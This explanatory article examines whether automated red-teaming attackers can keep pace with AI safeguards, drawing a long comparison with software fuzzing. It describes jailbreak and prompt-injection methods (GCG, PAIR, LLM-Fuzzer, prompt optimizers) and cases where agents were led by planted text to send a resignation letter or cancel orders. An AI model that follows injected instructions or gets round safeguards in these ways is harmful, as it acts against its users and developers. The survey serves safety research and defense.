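# Can automated attackers keep pace with defenses for AI systems?

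## What is an automated attacker, and what would keeping pace mean?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from huge amounts of text, and some of what they learn could help a person do serious harm. Developers therefore add safeguards meant to stop a model from giving harmful help or taking harmful actions. They test these safeguards by attacking their own systems to find failures before others do, a practice known as red teaming. At first, people did nearly all red teaming by hand. An automated attacker is a program, increasingly an AI model itself, that generates attacks, observes the results and improves the attacks without a person writing each one.

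Software engineers have long used a comparable technique called fuzzing, in which they run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes or other faults. Whether automated attackers can do the same job for AI safeguards depends on what people expect of them, and those who want red teaming to "keep pace" expect at least three different things.

### Safeguards and the two main ways they fail

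Current models work behind several layers of protection. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published shortly before the Astra model's release, describes a typical set of layers. The innermost is refusal training, in which the developer takes a model that has learned from general text and trains it further to decline certain requests. On OpenAI's own collection of jailbreak tests for cyberattack help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which leaves about one request in twelve for the other layers to catch.

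Those other layers include classifiers, which are models trained to sort text into permitted and forbidden kinds. An input classifier reads the user's request and an output classifier reads the reply. OpenAI also uses activation classifiers, which examine the model's internal numerical states as it runs. The conversation can continue after a classifier detects trouble. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, flagged requests went to an older and weaker model, Opus 4.8. The company said that more than 95% of sessions involved no such handover, in a passage quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Developers can also set these layers differently for different customers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers a single model in two configurations, and the version for general use has extra restrictions on biology and cybersecurity. A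 red-teaming result therefore applies to a particular configuration and may not carry over to the same model with other settings.

The outermost layer is account monitoring. Staff and software look for signs of misuse across many conversations, often after the fact, and the developer can then restrict or close an account. OpenAI has Astra refuse a broader range of requests from accounts the company considers higher risk. Anthropic's *Security* news page summarizes a September 2026 report on operations that the company's threat intelligence team identified and disrupted over eight months. Monitoring affects how to interpret red-teaming results, because an outsider who sends thousands of probing requests may lose the account before finishing, a risk that testers inside the company usually don't face.

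A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. For example, a pupil might ask an AI homework tutor that has been told never to give final answers for a short play in which a teacher reads out the answer key, and the tutor writes the play with the answers in it. That case is harmless, but the same kind of evasion can be dangerous when the forbidden material is about weapons. In a proposal for rating jailbreaks, Anthropic noted that some unlock only minor misbehavior while others unlock a wide range of harmful outputs, and that the field had no agreed scale for the difference. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests and are often templates that need only small changes from one request to the next.

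A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions in conflict with those of its developer or user. The victim is usually the user, and the attacker often plants the text in a web page, email or file that the model will read. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares the technique to phishing, the use of deceptive emails to trick people. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) demonstrates an attack on the company's browser agent, a model that reads pages and clicks on the user's behalf. An automated attacker placed an email in a test user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, treated the instructions as genuine and sent the resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

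Someone attempting a jailbreak writes the user's whole side of the conversation, while an attacker attempting an injection may control only a page banner or the body of one email, and has to hope the model reads it while doing another task.

### The attack loop

Automated attackers differ considerably in how they work, but nearly all repeat the same four steps: they propose an input, send it to the target, judge the response, and revise the input based on that judgment. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes most successful attacks on language models, including those people carry out by hand, as a loop of this kind.

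An experiment in OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) illustrates the loop. OpenAI trained GPT-Red to attack other models and tested it against an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. GPT-Red received a description of the system and a simulated copy to practice on. It sent the copy a message, observed what the simulated agent did, and adjusted the message. After a number of rounds, it used the resulting message on the real agent and achieved all three of its goals: it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

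How quickly such a loop makes progress depends partly on what the attacker can see. Black-box attackers see only a system's responses. White-box attackers also see its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behavior) and its internal states, so they can calculate which small changes to an input would push the model toward the output they want. Nasr and colleagues add an intermediate level, at which the attacker can't see inside the model but does receive the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs. With these probabilities, the attacker can tell when an attempt nearly worked, whereas a plain refusal looks the same however close the attempt came. In OpenAI's browser work, the attacker received a full record of the target's reasoning and actions after each trial, which OpenAI does not show to outside users.

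The other limit is the attack budget, meaning the queries, computing power, money or expert time that an attacker may use. Budgets vary enormously. Nasr and colleagues cite GCG, a white-box algorithm from 2023 that takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimize a suffix of only 20 tokens (a token is a word or fragment of a word). Anvil, an automated attacker that Anthropic built on Claude and announced in November 2026, reasons about its next move and needs far fewer. On the hardest of four cybersecurity benchmarks, it sent about 2,800 messages per completed task, according to *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. For comparison, the same report describes a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for the flaws they find, in which human testers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks on Anthropic's biological-weapons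 safeguards and found a high-severity jailbreak for one of eight test questions. Queries and expert hours are hard to convert into one another, so a claim that one attacker is "more efficient" than another needs to specify which resource it uses less of.

Researchers disagree about how large a budget a fair test should give the attacker. Nasr and colleagues follow the tradition of computer security and assume an attacker with ample resources. In their view, a defense that breaks after 24 hours of attack from a cluster of processors only delays the attacker and offers no real security. OpenAI's browser team sees value in delay because it considers prompt injection unlikely ever to be fully solved, and it aims to make attacks increasingly difficult and costly. Both positions seem reasonable for their purposes. A researcher who claims that a defense works should have to test it against the strongest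 attack available, while a company with a product already in use benefits whenever an attacker gives up.

An attacker's budget and access matter little unless the attacker uses them against the defense being tested. A static test replays a fixed list of known attacks, while an adaptive test has the attacker design or optimize attacks against the particular defense. The two can give very different results. Nasr and colleagues tested Spotlighting, a defense against prompt injection that uses special markers to set off the text a model should trust. They measured an attack success rate (the share of attacks that succeed) as low as 1% with a benchmark's stock attacks, but above 95% with their adaptive search. Static tests are therefore poor evidence about an attacker who can change tactics, but they are an easy way to check that old holes remain closed. OpenAI reruns earlier jailbreaks against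 new models for this reason.

### From human testers to programs

The idea of having one language model attack another goes back to *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022). The team, mostly at DeepMind, was motivated by the expense of paying people to write test cases, which limited the number and variety of failures they could find. As a cautionary example, they cited Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew after users provoked it into sending racist and sexual tweets to more than 50,000 followers. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked that one.

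Perez and colleagues replaced the human writers with a model that generated questions. A chatbot answered them, and a classifier marked the offensive answers. In the simplest version, the researchers did not train the question-writer for the task and only prompted it for a list of questions to ask someone. It produced half a million questions, of which 18,444 (3.7%) drew an offensive reply. The human-written dataset they used for comparison held 2,598 opening questions. This first version did not revise its attacks, but the team also tried versions that learned from earlier successes, including one that used reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward.

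Later in 2022, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues) described Anthropic's early work with human attackers. It reported that models trained on human feedback to be helpful and harmless became harder to red team as they grew larger. If that pattern holds, finding each new failure will take more human time as models grow, which strengthens the case for automation.

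By 2026 OpenAI had another reason to automate attacks, which was to train its models on successful ones so that they would learn to resist them. In its account of GPT-Red, the company said that human exercises could not supply enough examples or enough variety. Automation has not replaced people, though. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reported $300,000 in prizes for people who find ways to jailbreak models from leading companies.

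### Three meanings of keeping pace

In the least demanding sense, an automated attacker keeps pace if it can find some failure in each new defense. Nasr and colleagues apply this standard when they write that a defense that fails against any adaptive attack "cannot be considered robust". One failure is enough, whatever resources it took to find. An attacker that meets this standard is useful mainly for checking exaggerated claims. The developer may still know little about the defense's weaknesses, because one failure, perhaps a minor one, gives little indication of how many others exist or how serious they are.

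A company about to release a model has the more practical goal of finding its failures before outsiders do, at a cost it can bear. When it announced Anvil, Anthropic said that attackers may spend weeks or months on a model after release, while the developer has hours or days to test it beforehand. But the developer has advantages that outsiders lack. OpenAI lists white-box access, a detailed understanding of its own defenses, and computing power. It trained GPT-Red with as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs. The developer can also attack with a model whose own safeguards are off. When Anthropic switched on the safeguards of the model that drives Anvil, they blocked up to 97% of its red-teaming sessions, 智东西 reports. They would presumably also hinder an outsider with an ordinary account, but not one who runs a capable model without such safeguards.

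Anthropic set a target and a deadline for this second ambition. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it committed in February 2026 to build, by January 2027, an internal method that would match or exceed all the participants in its bug bounty combined at finding jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons safeguards. It declared the goal complete in October 2026. Anthropic also hoped that such a method would put it in a position to stay ahead of state-sponsored attackers. That is much harder to verify, because hostile governments don't provide a list of findings to compare against, as a bug bounty does.

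The most ambitious hope is that automated attackers will become so good at finding failures that a search that finds none is evidence of safety. Perez and colleagues made a qualified version of this argument in 2022, writing that if no test case elicits harmful behavior, there is evidence that the model is at low risk "on the distribution of tested cases". The qualification matters because a question-writer with blind spots leaves whole subjects untested. A classifier that misses harmful replies also makes a search look empty when it was not. Developers still have to draw conclusions from such searches when they decide on a release. In its June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that breaking its cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

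OpenAI's results with GPT-Red show why that kind of inference is hard. On one class of prompt injection, only 0.05% of GPT-Red's attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI had used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The low rate could therefore mean that the model now resists prompt injection in general, or only that it has learned to recognize the kinds of attacks GPT-Red uses.

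## What did fuzzing do for software, and where did it run out?

Fuzzing takes its name from fuzz, a program that began as a class assignment Barton Miller gave his graduate students in fall 1988, according to his University of Wisconsin–Madison page. Miller and two co-authors trace the idea to a stormy night when one of them was working on a Unix computer over a telephone line. The rain added stray characters to what he typed, and some of the programs he was using crashed. In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) tested systematically whether such input would crash programs.

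Their program produced streams of up to 100,000 random characters, which the researchers fed to 88 utilities, the everyday programs that come with Unix, such as text editors, compilers and mail readers. On the six versions of Unix that they tested widely, between 24.5% and 33.3% of the utilities crashed or hung (stopped responding). The version with the lowest rate was a commercial IBM release that had already been through product testing, and 12 of its 49 utilities still failed. One of the bugs came from the same programming habit that the Internet worm, an early self-spreading malicious program, had exploited as one of its ways into other people's computers.

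Miller and his co-authors deliberately used a coarse standard of failure. They counted a run as a success if the program ended normally, whatever it printed. Proving the utilities correct mathematically would have taken far too much work, and they offered random testing as a low-effort complement to other methods.

The crude method kept finding faults for decades. Miller's group repeated the test five years later and reported in *Fuzz Revisited* (1995) that a "distressingly large number" of utilities still crashed. *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing* (Miller, Zhang and Heymann, 2020) reported crashes or hangs in 9 of 74 utilities on Linux, 12 of 76 on MacOS and 15 of 78 on FreeBSD, which are failure rates of 12% to 19%.

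### One cycle of a coverage-guided fuzzer

Purely random input rarely gets far into a program, because most programs check the beginning of their input and reject nonsense. Modern fuzzers get further by recording which parts of the code each input runs and using that record to choose what to try next. These fuzzers are called coverage-guided, after code coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests have run.

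Suppose a label printer's program accepts three characters. If the first is not "#", the program prints them unchanged. If the first is "#" and the second is "R", it reads the third as a digit and prints that many stars. The programmer set aside memory for eight stars and forgot that the digit could be nine.

The fuzzer starts from a seed, an ordinary valid input such as "cat". It makes a mutation, a small random change such as replacing one character, and runs the program on the result. "Bat" and "cap" go through the same code as "cat", so the fuzzer discards them. After a few hundred tries it produces "#at". The label still prints normally, but tracking code added to the program shows that "#at" took a branch no earlier input had taken, so the fuzzer keeps it as a new seed. Mutating "#at" eventually produces "#Rt", which reaches the star-printing code and also becomes a seed. Mutating "#Rt"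 eventually produces "#R9".

The ninth star now lands outside the memory set aside for it. One misplaced character may not stop a program, so developers usually fuzz a version with a sanitizer, extra checks that halt the program at the first illegal use of memory. The fuzzer saves "#R9" with the sanitizer's report. The developer replays the input, adds the missing check and keeps the input for future tests.

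Saving the intermediate seeds greatly reduces the number of tries a fuzzer needs. Each character has 256 possible values, so a program that guessed all three at once would have one chance in 256³, or about 16.8 million, of producing "#R9". If a fuzzer changes one random position to a random value and always works from its latest seed, each try has one chance in 768 (3 × 256) of making the next step. It needs about 2,300 tries on average to make all three. At a thousand runs per second, that takes two or three seconds, compared with more than four and a half hours for blind guessing. Real fuzzers gain less than this because they spread their effort over many seeds.

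### Why it worked so well

Google's OSS-Fuzz service, launched in 2016, runs this cycle on open-source software at no charge to its maintainers. By May 2025, according to the *OSS-Fuzz* project page, it had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities (bugs that an attacker could exploit) and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* reports that more than 1,300 projects are now in the service.

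When fuzzers were first used at scale, people worried that they would help attackers find vulnerabilities faster, as Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) recall in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. Fuzzers did help attackers do this, but fuzzing has since become a standard part of software defense.

Fuzzing worked because of four properties of ordinary software. A test run takes almost no time or computing power, a crash is an unambiguous failure, code coverage shows where to look next, and fixed bugs usually stay fixed. Anyone who wants to fuzz AI safeguards has to find a substitute for each property or manage without it.

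A fuzzer commonly tries hundreds or thousands of inputs per second, so it doesn't matter that nearly all of them are useless. To keep up that speed, fuzzers limit the size of each input and the time each run may take, often to between 1 and 10 milliseconds. These limits make ordinary fuzzing very unlikely to find some flaws. GitHub describes one in libxml2, a widely used library for reading structured documents, that appears only with an input larger than two gigabytes, and another in the PDF reader Poppler that took 12 hours to trigger.

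When a fuzzer reports a crash, people don't have to decide whether the result matters. Kilian and Ingram (2026) report in *From Finding to Fixing* that OSS-Fuzz has a false-positive rate of nearly zero, while AI agents that scan code often report problems that don't exist. The same mechanical check can make an AI agent's findings reliable. Carlini and colleagues sent the makers of Firefox 112 bugs found by the model Claude Opus 4.6, all of a type that a sanitizer can confirm, and every one was real. But a program can give a wrong answer or reveal a password without crashing, and a fuzzer will count that run as a success unless someone has written a check for that particular fault.

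Coverage is most useful when it is low, because it then shows developers how much code fuzzing has missed. GStreamer, which plays media files on many Linux desktops, had been in OSS-Fuzz for seven years when a GitHub researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in it in December 2024. The gap was visible in its coverage, which was only about 19%, compared with 93% for the compression library bzip2. A coverage report also lists the missed code line by line. It is much less clear whether anything comparable can be measured for a neural network. GitHub also warns that developers can mistake enrollment in OSS-Fuzz for protection. Some enrolled projects fail to build, so the service never fuzzes them.

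Repairs last because a conventional program usually does the same thing each time it receives the same input. A developer can replay the saved crash, change the faulty lines and confirm that the crash is gone. If a later edit brings the fault back, the saved input will probably expose it. In *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, Ding and Le Goues examined 23,907 bugs from 316 projects and found that OSS-Fuzz often caught bugs quickly and developers often patched them quickly. Since July 2026, Google has had an AI agent draft some of the patches. Before a maintainer sees a draft, an automated test checks that it compiles, stops the crash and breaks none of the program's existing tests, and a Google engineer reviews it.

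### The price of the next bug

As developers fix the bugs a fuzzer finds, the same fuzzer on the same machines finds fewer bugs. The obvious response is to add machines. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, set out to measure how much the extra machines help, using two popular coverage-guided fuzzers, LibFuzzer and AFL.

They ran LibFuzzer for six hours on each of 263 programs from OSS-Fuzz and each of 25 programs from a Google benchmark, in which every program contains at least one known vulnerability. They ran AFL for at least four days on each of six more programs. With repetitions, the experiments would have taken a single processor over four years. They rescaled their timings to estimate the effect of adding machines, rather than running thousands of them, assuming that twice as many machines would produce inputs twice as fast. This ignores the overhead of sharing discoveries between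 machines, so real fleets would do somewhat worse.

Each doubling of the number of machines found roughly the same number of additional bugs in a fixed amount of time. If each doubling finds one more bug, finding ten more takes 1,024 times as many machines. Code coverage grew just as slowly or more slowly. On the network analyzer Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did. Adding machines helped far more with finding known bugs again. Böhme and Falk calculated that 512 machines could find in under a minute the benchmark vulnerabilities that took one machine 5 hours and 40 minutes.

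They illustrate the consequences with an imagined case. Google has fuzzed its software on 25,000 machines for a month and stopped finding bugs. It then rents 2.5 million machines, a hundred times as many, and in another month finds five new critical bugs, which it fixes. An attacker who then runs the same fuzzer for a month on 5 million machines, twice Google's number, has at most about a 15% chance of finding an unknown critical bug. With 250 million machines, the attacker finds at most five.

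The 15% looks low even by their own law. A hundredfold increase is about 6.6 doublings, so five bugs amount to about 0.75 per doubling, and an attacker with twice Google's fleet might expect to find up to that many. With either number, once a defender has searched thoroughly and fixed everything found, an attacker with the same tool needs far more computing power to find anything new.

Bugs become so expensive because some are much harder to trigger than others. Let pᵢ be the probability that one random input exposes bug i. Then n inputs all miss that bug with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, and the expected number of bugs found is

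S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ],

where the sum runs over all the bugs in the program. A bug that one input in a thousand exposes will probably turn up within a few thousand runs, while a one-in-a-million bug takes a few million. Böhme and Falk simulated a program with a thousand bugs. The chance of finding a given bug on one machine ranged from near certainty down to about one in four billion, with similar numbers of bugs at each halving of the odds. Each doubling of the machines brought another batch of similar size within reach, as in the real experiments. The law fails if all the bugs are equally easy to trigger or if only one remains. A developer can't usually know that either is true.

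The law also applies to only one fuzzer at a time. Böhme and Falk advise building smarter fuzzers instead of buying more machines, and a practitioner they quote says that better mutations and feedback can reduce the resources needed to find a bug by orders of magnitude. The imagined case therefore offers a defender only limited reassurance, because an attacker who searches differently may find in an afternoon what the defender's fuzzer would need millions of machines to find.

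### Running a line without exposing its fault

In the label printer, "#R4" runs the same star-printing code as "#R9" and does no harm. A test suite could run every line of that program many times without including a request for nine stars. GitHub gives a more realistic example, a web server function that a fuzzer had run 1,910 times without a problem. The function divides by a quantity that becomes zero when one field of the request is exactly 4,312, and no input had contained that value. Google drew the same lesson in 2024 from a flaw in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. The flaw had probably been there for two decades. The Hacker News (2024) quotes the company as saying line coverage "is not a guarantee that a function is free of bugs".

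FFmpeg shows that testing can run a line of code many times without detecting the flaw in it. Many programs use FFmpeg to read and write video, and few projects have been fuzzed more. Google (2014) described fuzzing it continuously for more than two years, first on about 500 processor cores and eventually on 2,000. In April 2026, Anthropic announced *Project Glasswing* (2026), a program that gives selected organizations an AI model to help secure their software. The announcement described a 16-year-old FFmpeg vulnerability that the model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found in a line of code automated testing tools had run five million times.

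Carlini and colleagues explain why the tests never exposed the bug. In H.264, a common video format, each frame consists of one or more slices. FFmpeg numbers the slices and keeps a table of which slice owns each part of the picture. Before decoding, it fills the table with 65,535, which means "no slice here". Ordinary video has only a handful of slices per frame, so no real slice gets that number. But if someone builds a frame with 65,536 slices, one of them gets it. The decoder then treats empty space at the edge of the picture as part of that slice and writes outside its memory.

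Random changes to an ordinary video file are very unlikely to produce such a frame. Coverage feedback offers little help, because decoding a frame with 500 slices runs much the same code as decoding one with five. Mythos Preview instead read the source code, guessed where a fault might be, and ran the program to test its guesses. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost roughly $10,000 and found several other vulnerabilities.

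The flaw is less alarming than readers might infer from the figure of "five million". It lets an attacker write only a few bytes in the wrong place, and Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to turn into a working attack, so they did not rate it critical. It also illustrates a repair problem that fuzzing doesn't solve. The underlying mistake dates from 2003 but became a vulnerability only in 2010, when programmers reorganized the code around it.

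Fuzzing is still useful alongside AI agents that read code. In *Fuzzers vs. AI*, Groß (2026) compared two systems that Google runs on V8, the part of Chrome that executes JavaScript: Fuzzilli, a specialized fuzzer, and Big Sleep, an AI agent that reviews new code every day. From April to September 2026, the agent found 45 vulnerabilities and the fuzzer found 37, with an overlap of 25%. This comparison tends to underestimate overlap, and dedicated experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 gave a figure of roughly 60%. On either estimate, each system would have missed many flaws that the other could find.

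The comparison also shows that counting failures takes more judgment than detecting them. Fuzzilli had filed 178 reports labeled as vulnerabilities and Big Sleep 95, which would have put the fuzzer well ahead. Groß kept only reports that had led to at least one fix and that developers had not marked as duplicates or intended behavior, which left 37 from Fuzzilli and 45 from Big Sleep.

### When no crash settles the matter

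Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data transfer program with more than twenty billion installations, on devices from phones to cars. He was promised access to Mythos Preview, but after weeks of delay he accepted another user's offer to scan curl with it and send him the results. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* describes the report he received in May 2026, which covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities".

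Stenberg and his security team spent several hours on the five reported vulnerabilities and confirmed one, of low severity. Three were false positives that described shortcomings curl's documentation already mentions, and the other was a bug with no security consequences. The report also described about twenty other bugs, with very few false alarms. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model had been "primarily marketing", since he saw no sign that it found more advanced problems than earlier AI tools had.

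One scan of one project isn't enough to judge how good the model is, and curl was an unusually hard target because it had been through years of fuzzing and other AI tools had prompted between two and three hundred fixes in the preceding eight to ten months. Stenberg thought it natural that the earlier tools had found more, because they came first and had easier bugs to find. His experience fits the pattern that Böhme and Falk measured in fuzzers, but it's far too small a sample to show that the effort AI agents need to find new bugs also grows exponentially.

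The curl case differs from FFmpeg mainly in how findings were verified. In FFmpeg, a sanitizer confirmed each crash, and Carlini and colleagues had no false positives. The curl scan found no memory errors of that kind, and the model checked its candidates by rereading the source code. People who knew the project had to settle the remaining dispute, which was about what curl should do and whether behavior described in its documentation can count as a vulnerability. Whether a chatbot's answer amounts to harmful help is a similar matter of judgment.

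At larger scale, this kind of checking now limits how much software AI models can help secure. Anthropic's May 2026 update on *Project Glasswing* covered 1,752 findings in open-source software that the model Mythos Preview had rated high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, judged 90.6% of them to be real vulnerabilities but only 62.4% to be that severe. By October, people had been able to review about 6,000 of the model's more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities from six months of scanning, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

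## How do automated attackers search for failures in a model?

The fuzzer in the label-printer example reached "#R9" after a few thousand tries because it could recognize "#at" and "#Rt" as progress. An attacker testing a chatbot usually sees no sign of progress until an attempt works. The main kinds of automated attacker make up for this in different ways, each of which requires more access to the model, uses more computing power or produces less varied attacks.

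### Why language gives a search little to climb

Many search methods make a small change, check whether the result has improved, and keep the change if it has. Text is poorly suited to this. An image can become slightly brighter, but there is nothing between the words "teacher" and "pirate", so the smallest possible change to a prompt adds, removes or replaces a whole token. There are also many such changes to try. If a model's vocabulary has 30,000 tokens, a 20-token string has about 600,000 neighbors that differ by one token, and more than 10⁸⁹ strings of that length are possible.

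The effect of a small change to a prompt is hard to predict, because two prompts that mean the same thing to a person can get opposite responses. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) found that attacks similar to earlier successes were modestly more likely to succeed. In each round, a model wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests, with training between rounds. Tava compared the attacks by their embeddings, lists of numbers that a separate model produces so that similar texts get similar numbers. Attacks that most resembled a success from the previous round succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those that most resembled a failure.

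A refusal gives an automated attacker little information about what to try next. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the judge reports only success or failure. About 85% of batches of 16 attempts (0.99¹⁶) will contain only failures, so the search will have no basis for preferring one attempt to another. Most attackers therefore need a finer measure than success or failure.

### Mutating a pool of prompts

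*LLM-Fuzzer* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) applies fuzzing to language models as directly as possible. The tool, also known as GPTFuzzer, starts with 77 jailbreak templates written by people, each with a blank for the harmful question. In every cycle it picks a template, changes it, fills in the blank and sends the result to the target. An ordinary fuzzer's random character changes would turn a paragraph into nonsense, so the tool uses GPT-3.5 to write another template in the same style, blend two templates, or lengthen, shorten or rephrase one. A small classifier, trained on 7,700 replies labeled by the researchers, scores each reply 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and the tool adds successful templates to the pool.

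LLM-Fuzzer needs only black-box access and costs very little. The researchers tested it on 100 questions that none of the 77 templates could get either of two models to answer, allowing up to 500 queries for each question. It got GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer about 97 of them, after an average of 225 queries and about five cents' worth of tokens. It got a small version of Meta's Llama 2 to answer 90, after an average of 345 queries and about six cents' worth. Both models are weak by current standards. In a separate test, the five best templates got answers to more than 80% of the questions from several models the tool had never attacked, including Claude 1 and PaLM 2, but did much worse on Google's newer Gemini.

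Unlike a modern fuzzer, the tool adds only successes to its pool, so it would have thrown away a harmless stepping stone like "#at". Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their tool has neither code coverage nor program crashes to guide it. Early "fuzzers" for language models thus lacked the coverage signal that drives modern fuzzing, and the conference slides from Yu's team list a "coverage-guided LLM fuzzer" as future work.

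They could still get partial credit in another way. In a second experiment, Yu and colleagues tried each new template on all 100 questions, so its score could be anything from 0% to 100%. The tool could then distinguish a template that worked on 20 questions from one that worked on 10. After 50,000 queries, its best template for Llama 2 worked on 58% of the questions, and its best five together worked on 85%.

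With scores of this kind, it matters a great deal which template the tool changes next. LLM-Fuzzer arranges the templates as a family tree and works down from the top, at each level choosing the branch with the highest value of

r/n + √(2 ln N / n),

where n is the number of times the search has visited the branch, r is the total reward from those visits, and N is the number of visits to its parent. The first term favors branches that have worked and the second favors branches the search has neglected. If the parent has had 100 visits, the second term is about 3.0 for a branch visited once and 0.4 for a branch visited 50 times. When the researchers replaced this rule with random choice, the best template worked on only 34% of the questions. Removing any one of the five kinds of change cost at most about six percentage points.

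Even with the second term, the standard rule kept selecting descendants of a few successful templates. Yu and colleagues reduced the problem by sometimes stopping partway down the tree and by giving less reward to long lines of descent. They found that these changes produced a more even tree and better templates.

### Following the gradient

An attacker with white-box access can use the model's gradients to estimate which small changes to a prompt will bring the attack closer to success. The usual method is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced. GCG adds a short string of tokens to the end of a harmful request and adjusts the string to make a compliant reply more probable. That probability can rise a thousandfold before the visible reply changes.

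At each step, the algorithm computes a gradient, which measures how the score would respond to tiny changes at each position in the string. It uses the gradient to estimate which tokens in the vocabulary would most improve the score at each position, and shortlists them. It then draws several hundred single-token replacements from the shortlists, runs the model on each resulting string, and starts the next step from the best one.

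The trial runs are necessary because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, and replacing a token is a large change. The estimate can therefore be badly wrong, and only a trial can show whether it is. This is why one string takes the 256,000 queries mentioned earlier. Even so, each step tries fewer than one in a thousand of the 600,000 possible replacements in the example above. The trials also use nearly all the computing power. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) estimated the computation needed for a version with 128 trials per step. For large models, assuming that a gradient calculation takes a third less or a third more computation changed the total by only about 1%.

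An outsider can't run this search on a model whose weights are secret, and can only optimize a string on an open model and hope that it also works on the secret one. The search can also get stuck. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) ran GCG against models that developers had trained to resist prompt injection. GCG could spend thousands of steps per example and still fail on most examples.

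The same work had much more success with a variant called Checkpoint-GCG, which uses copies of the model saved at intervals during that training. The attacker first breaks an early copy that has barely learned to resist, then uses the resulting attack as the starting point for the next copy, and so on to the finished model. Almost half of the successful attacks needed fewer than 1,000 steps in total across all the copies. Ordinary GCG did no better when given as many steps as the variant, so its problem was evidently a bad starting point rather than too few steps. The saved copies, which normally only the developer has, play much the same role as "#at" and "#Rt" did for the label printer.

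### Having a model revise the attack

Attackers without access to the weights can replace the calculation with a language model's judgment. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023) introduced PAIR, in which an attacker model reads its previous prompt, the target's reply and a judge's score, then writes a new prompt. If the wording of a refusal suggests that a particular phrase triggered it, the attacker might disguise the request differently. The method needs no specialized processors, and it found jailbreaks for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini Pro in a handful of queries. It was less successful against Llama 2 and the first two generations of Claude.

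In a recent comparison, methods that used feedback from failed attempts did worse than one that ignored it. *RED-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave several methods 120 attempts at each request in a standard set from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests for testing. The attacker was always a version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. PAIR succeeded on an average of 14% of requests across four targets and three ways of writing the initial attack. TAP, which explores several revisions at once in a branching tree, succeeded on 15%. Having the attacker write 120 separate attempts with no feedback succeeded on 56%.

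A likely reason is that each revision stays close to the previous attempt, while independent attempts vary more. A small model may also be bad at working out why it failed. The comparison shows that independent attempts are a strong baseline, and a new search method should have to beat them on an equal budget. It's unclear from this comparison how well a far more capable attacker, such as the Claude-based Anvil, would use the same feedback.

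In *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026) used three existing general-purpose prompt optimizers from DSPy, a programming toolkit, as attackers. Developers normally use such programs to find the instructions that make a model perform best on a task, such as answering customers' questions. The researchers replaced the measure of performance with a danger score. GPT-5.1 rated each answer from 0 for a clear refusal to 1 for detailed help with serious harm, and the optimizers searched for instructions that raised the average score.

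A graded score gives the search partial credit for replies that are merely evasive, and averaging over many questions reduces the effect of chance. SIMBA, the most effective of the three optimizers, ran for only four steps at most, on batches of 16 questions from a training set of 150. It raised the average danger score from 0.09 to 0.79 for Qwen3-8B, from 0.22 to 0.62 for Llama 4 Maverick, from 0.05 to 0.35 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 0.65 to 0.77 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

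These are average ratings, not success rates, so an average of 0.35 could mean about a third of the answers were extremely dangerous or all of them were borderline. The optimizers also changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. A company that builds a product on the model can usually write those instructions, but users of a finished chatbot can't. The results therefore apply more to a malicious or careless developer than to an ordinary user.

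### Keeping variety on purpose

All these searches tend to concentrate on whatever works. One way to prevent this is MAP-Elites, a method from evolutionary computation that keeps the best example of each of many kinds instead of the best overall. *AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) credits Rainbow Teaming (2024) with bringing this idea to red teaming. The paper's own system has a coding agent rewrite the whole attack program.

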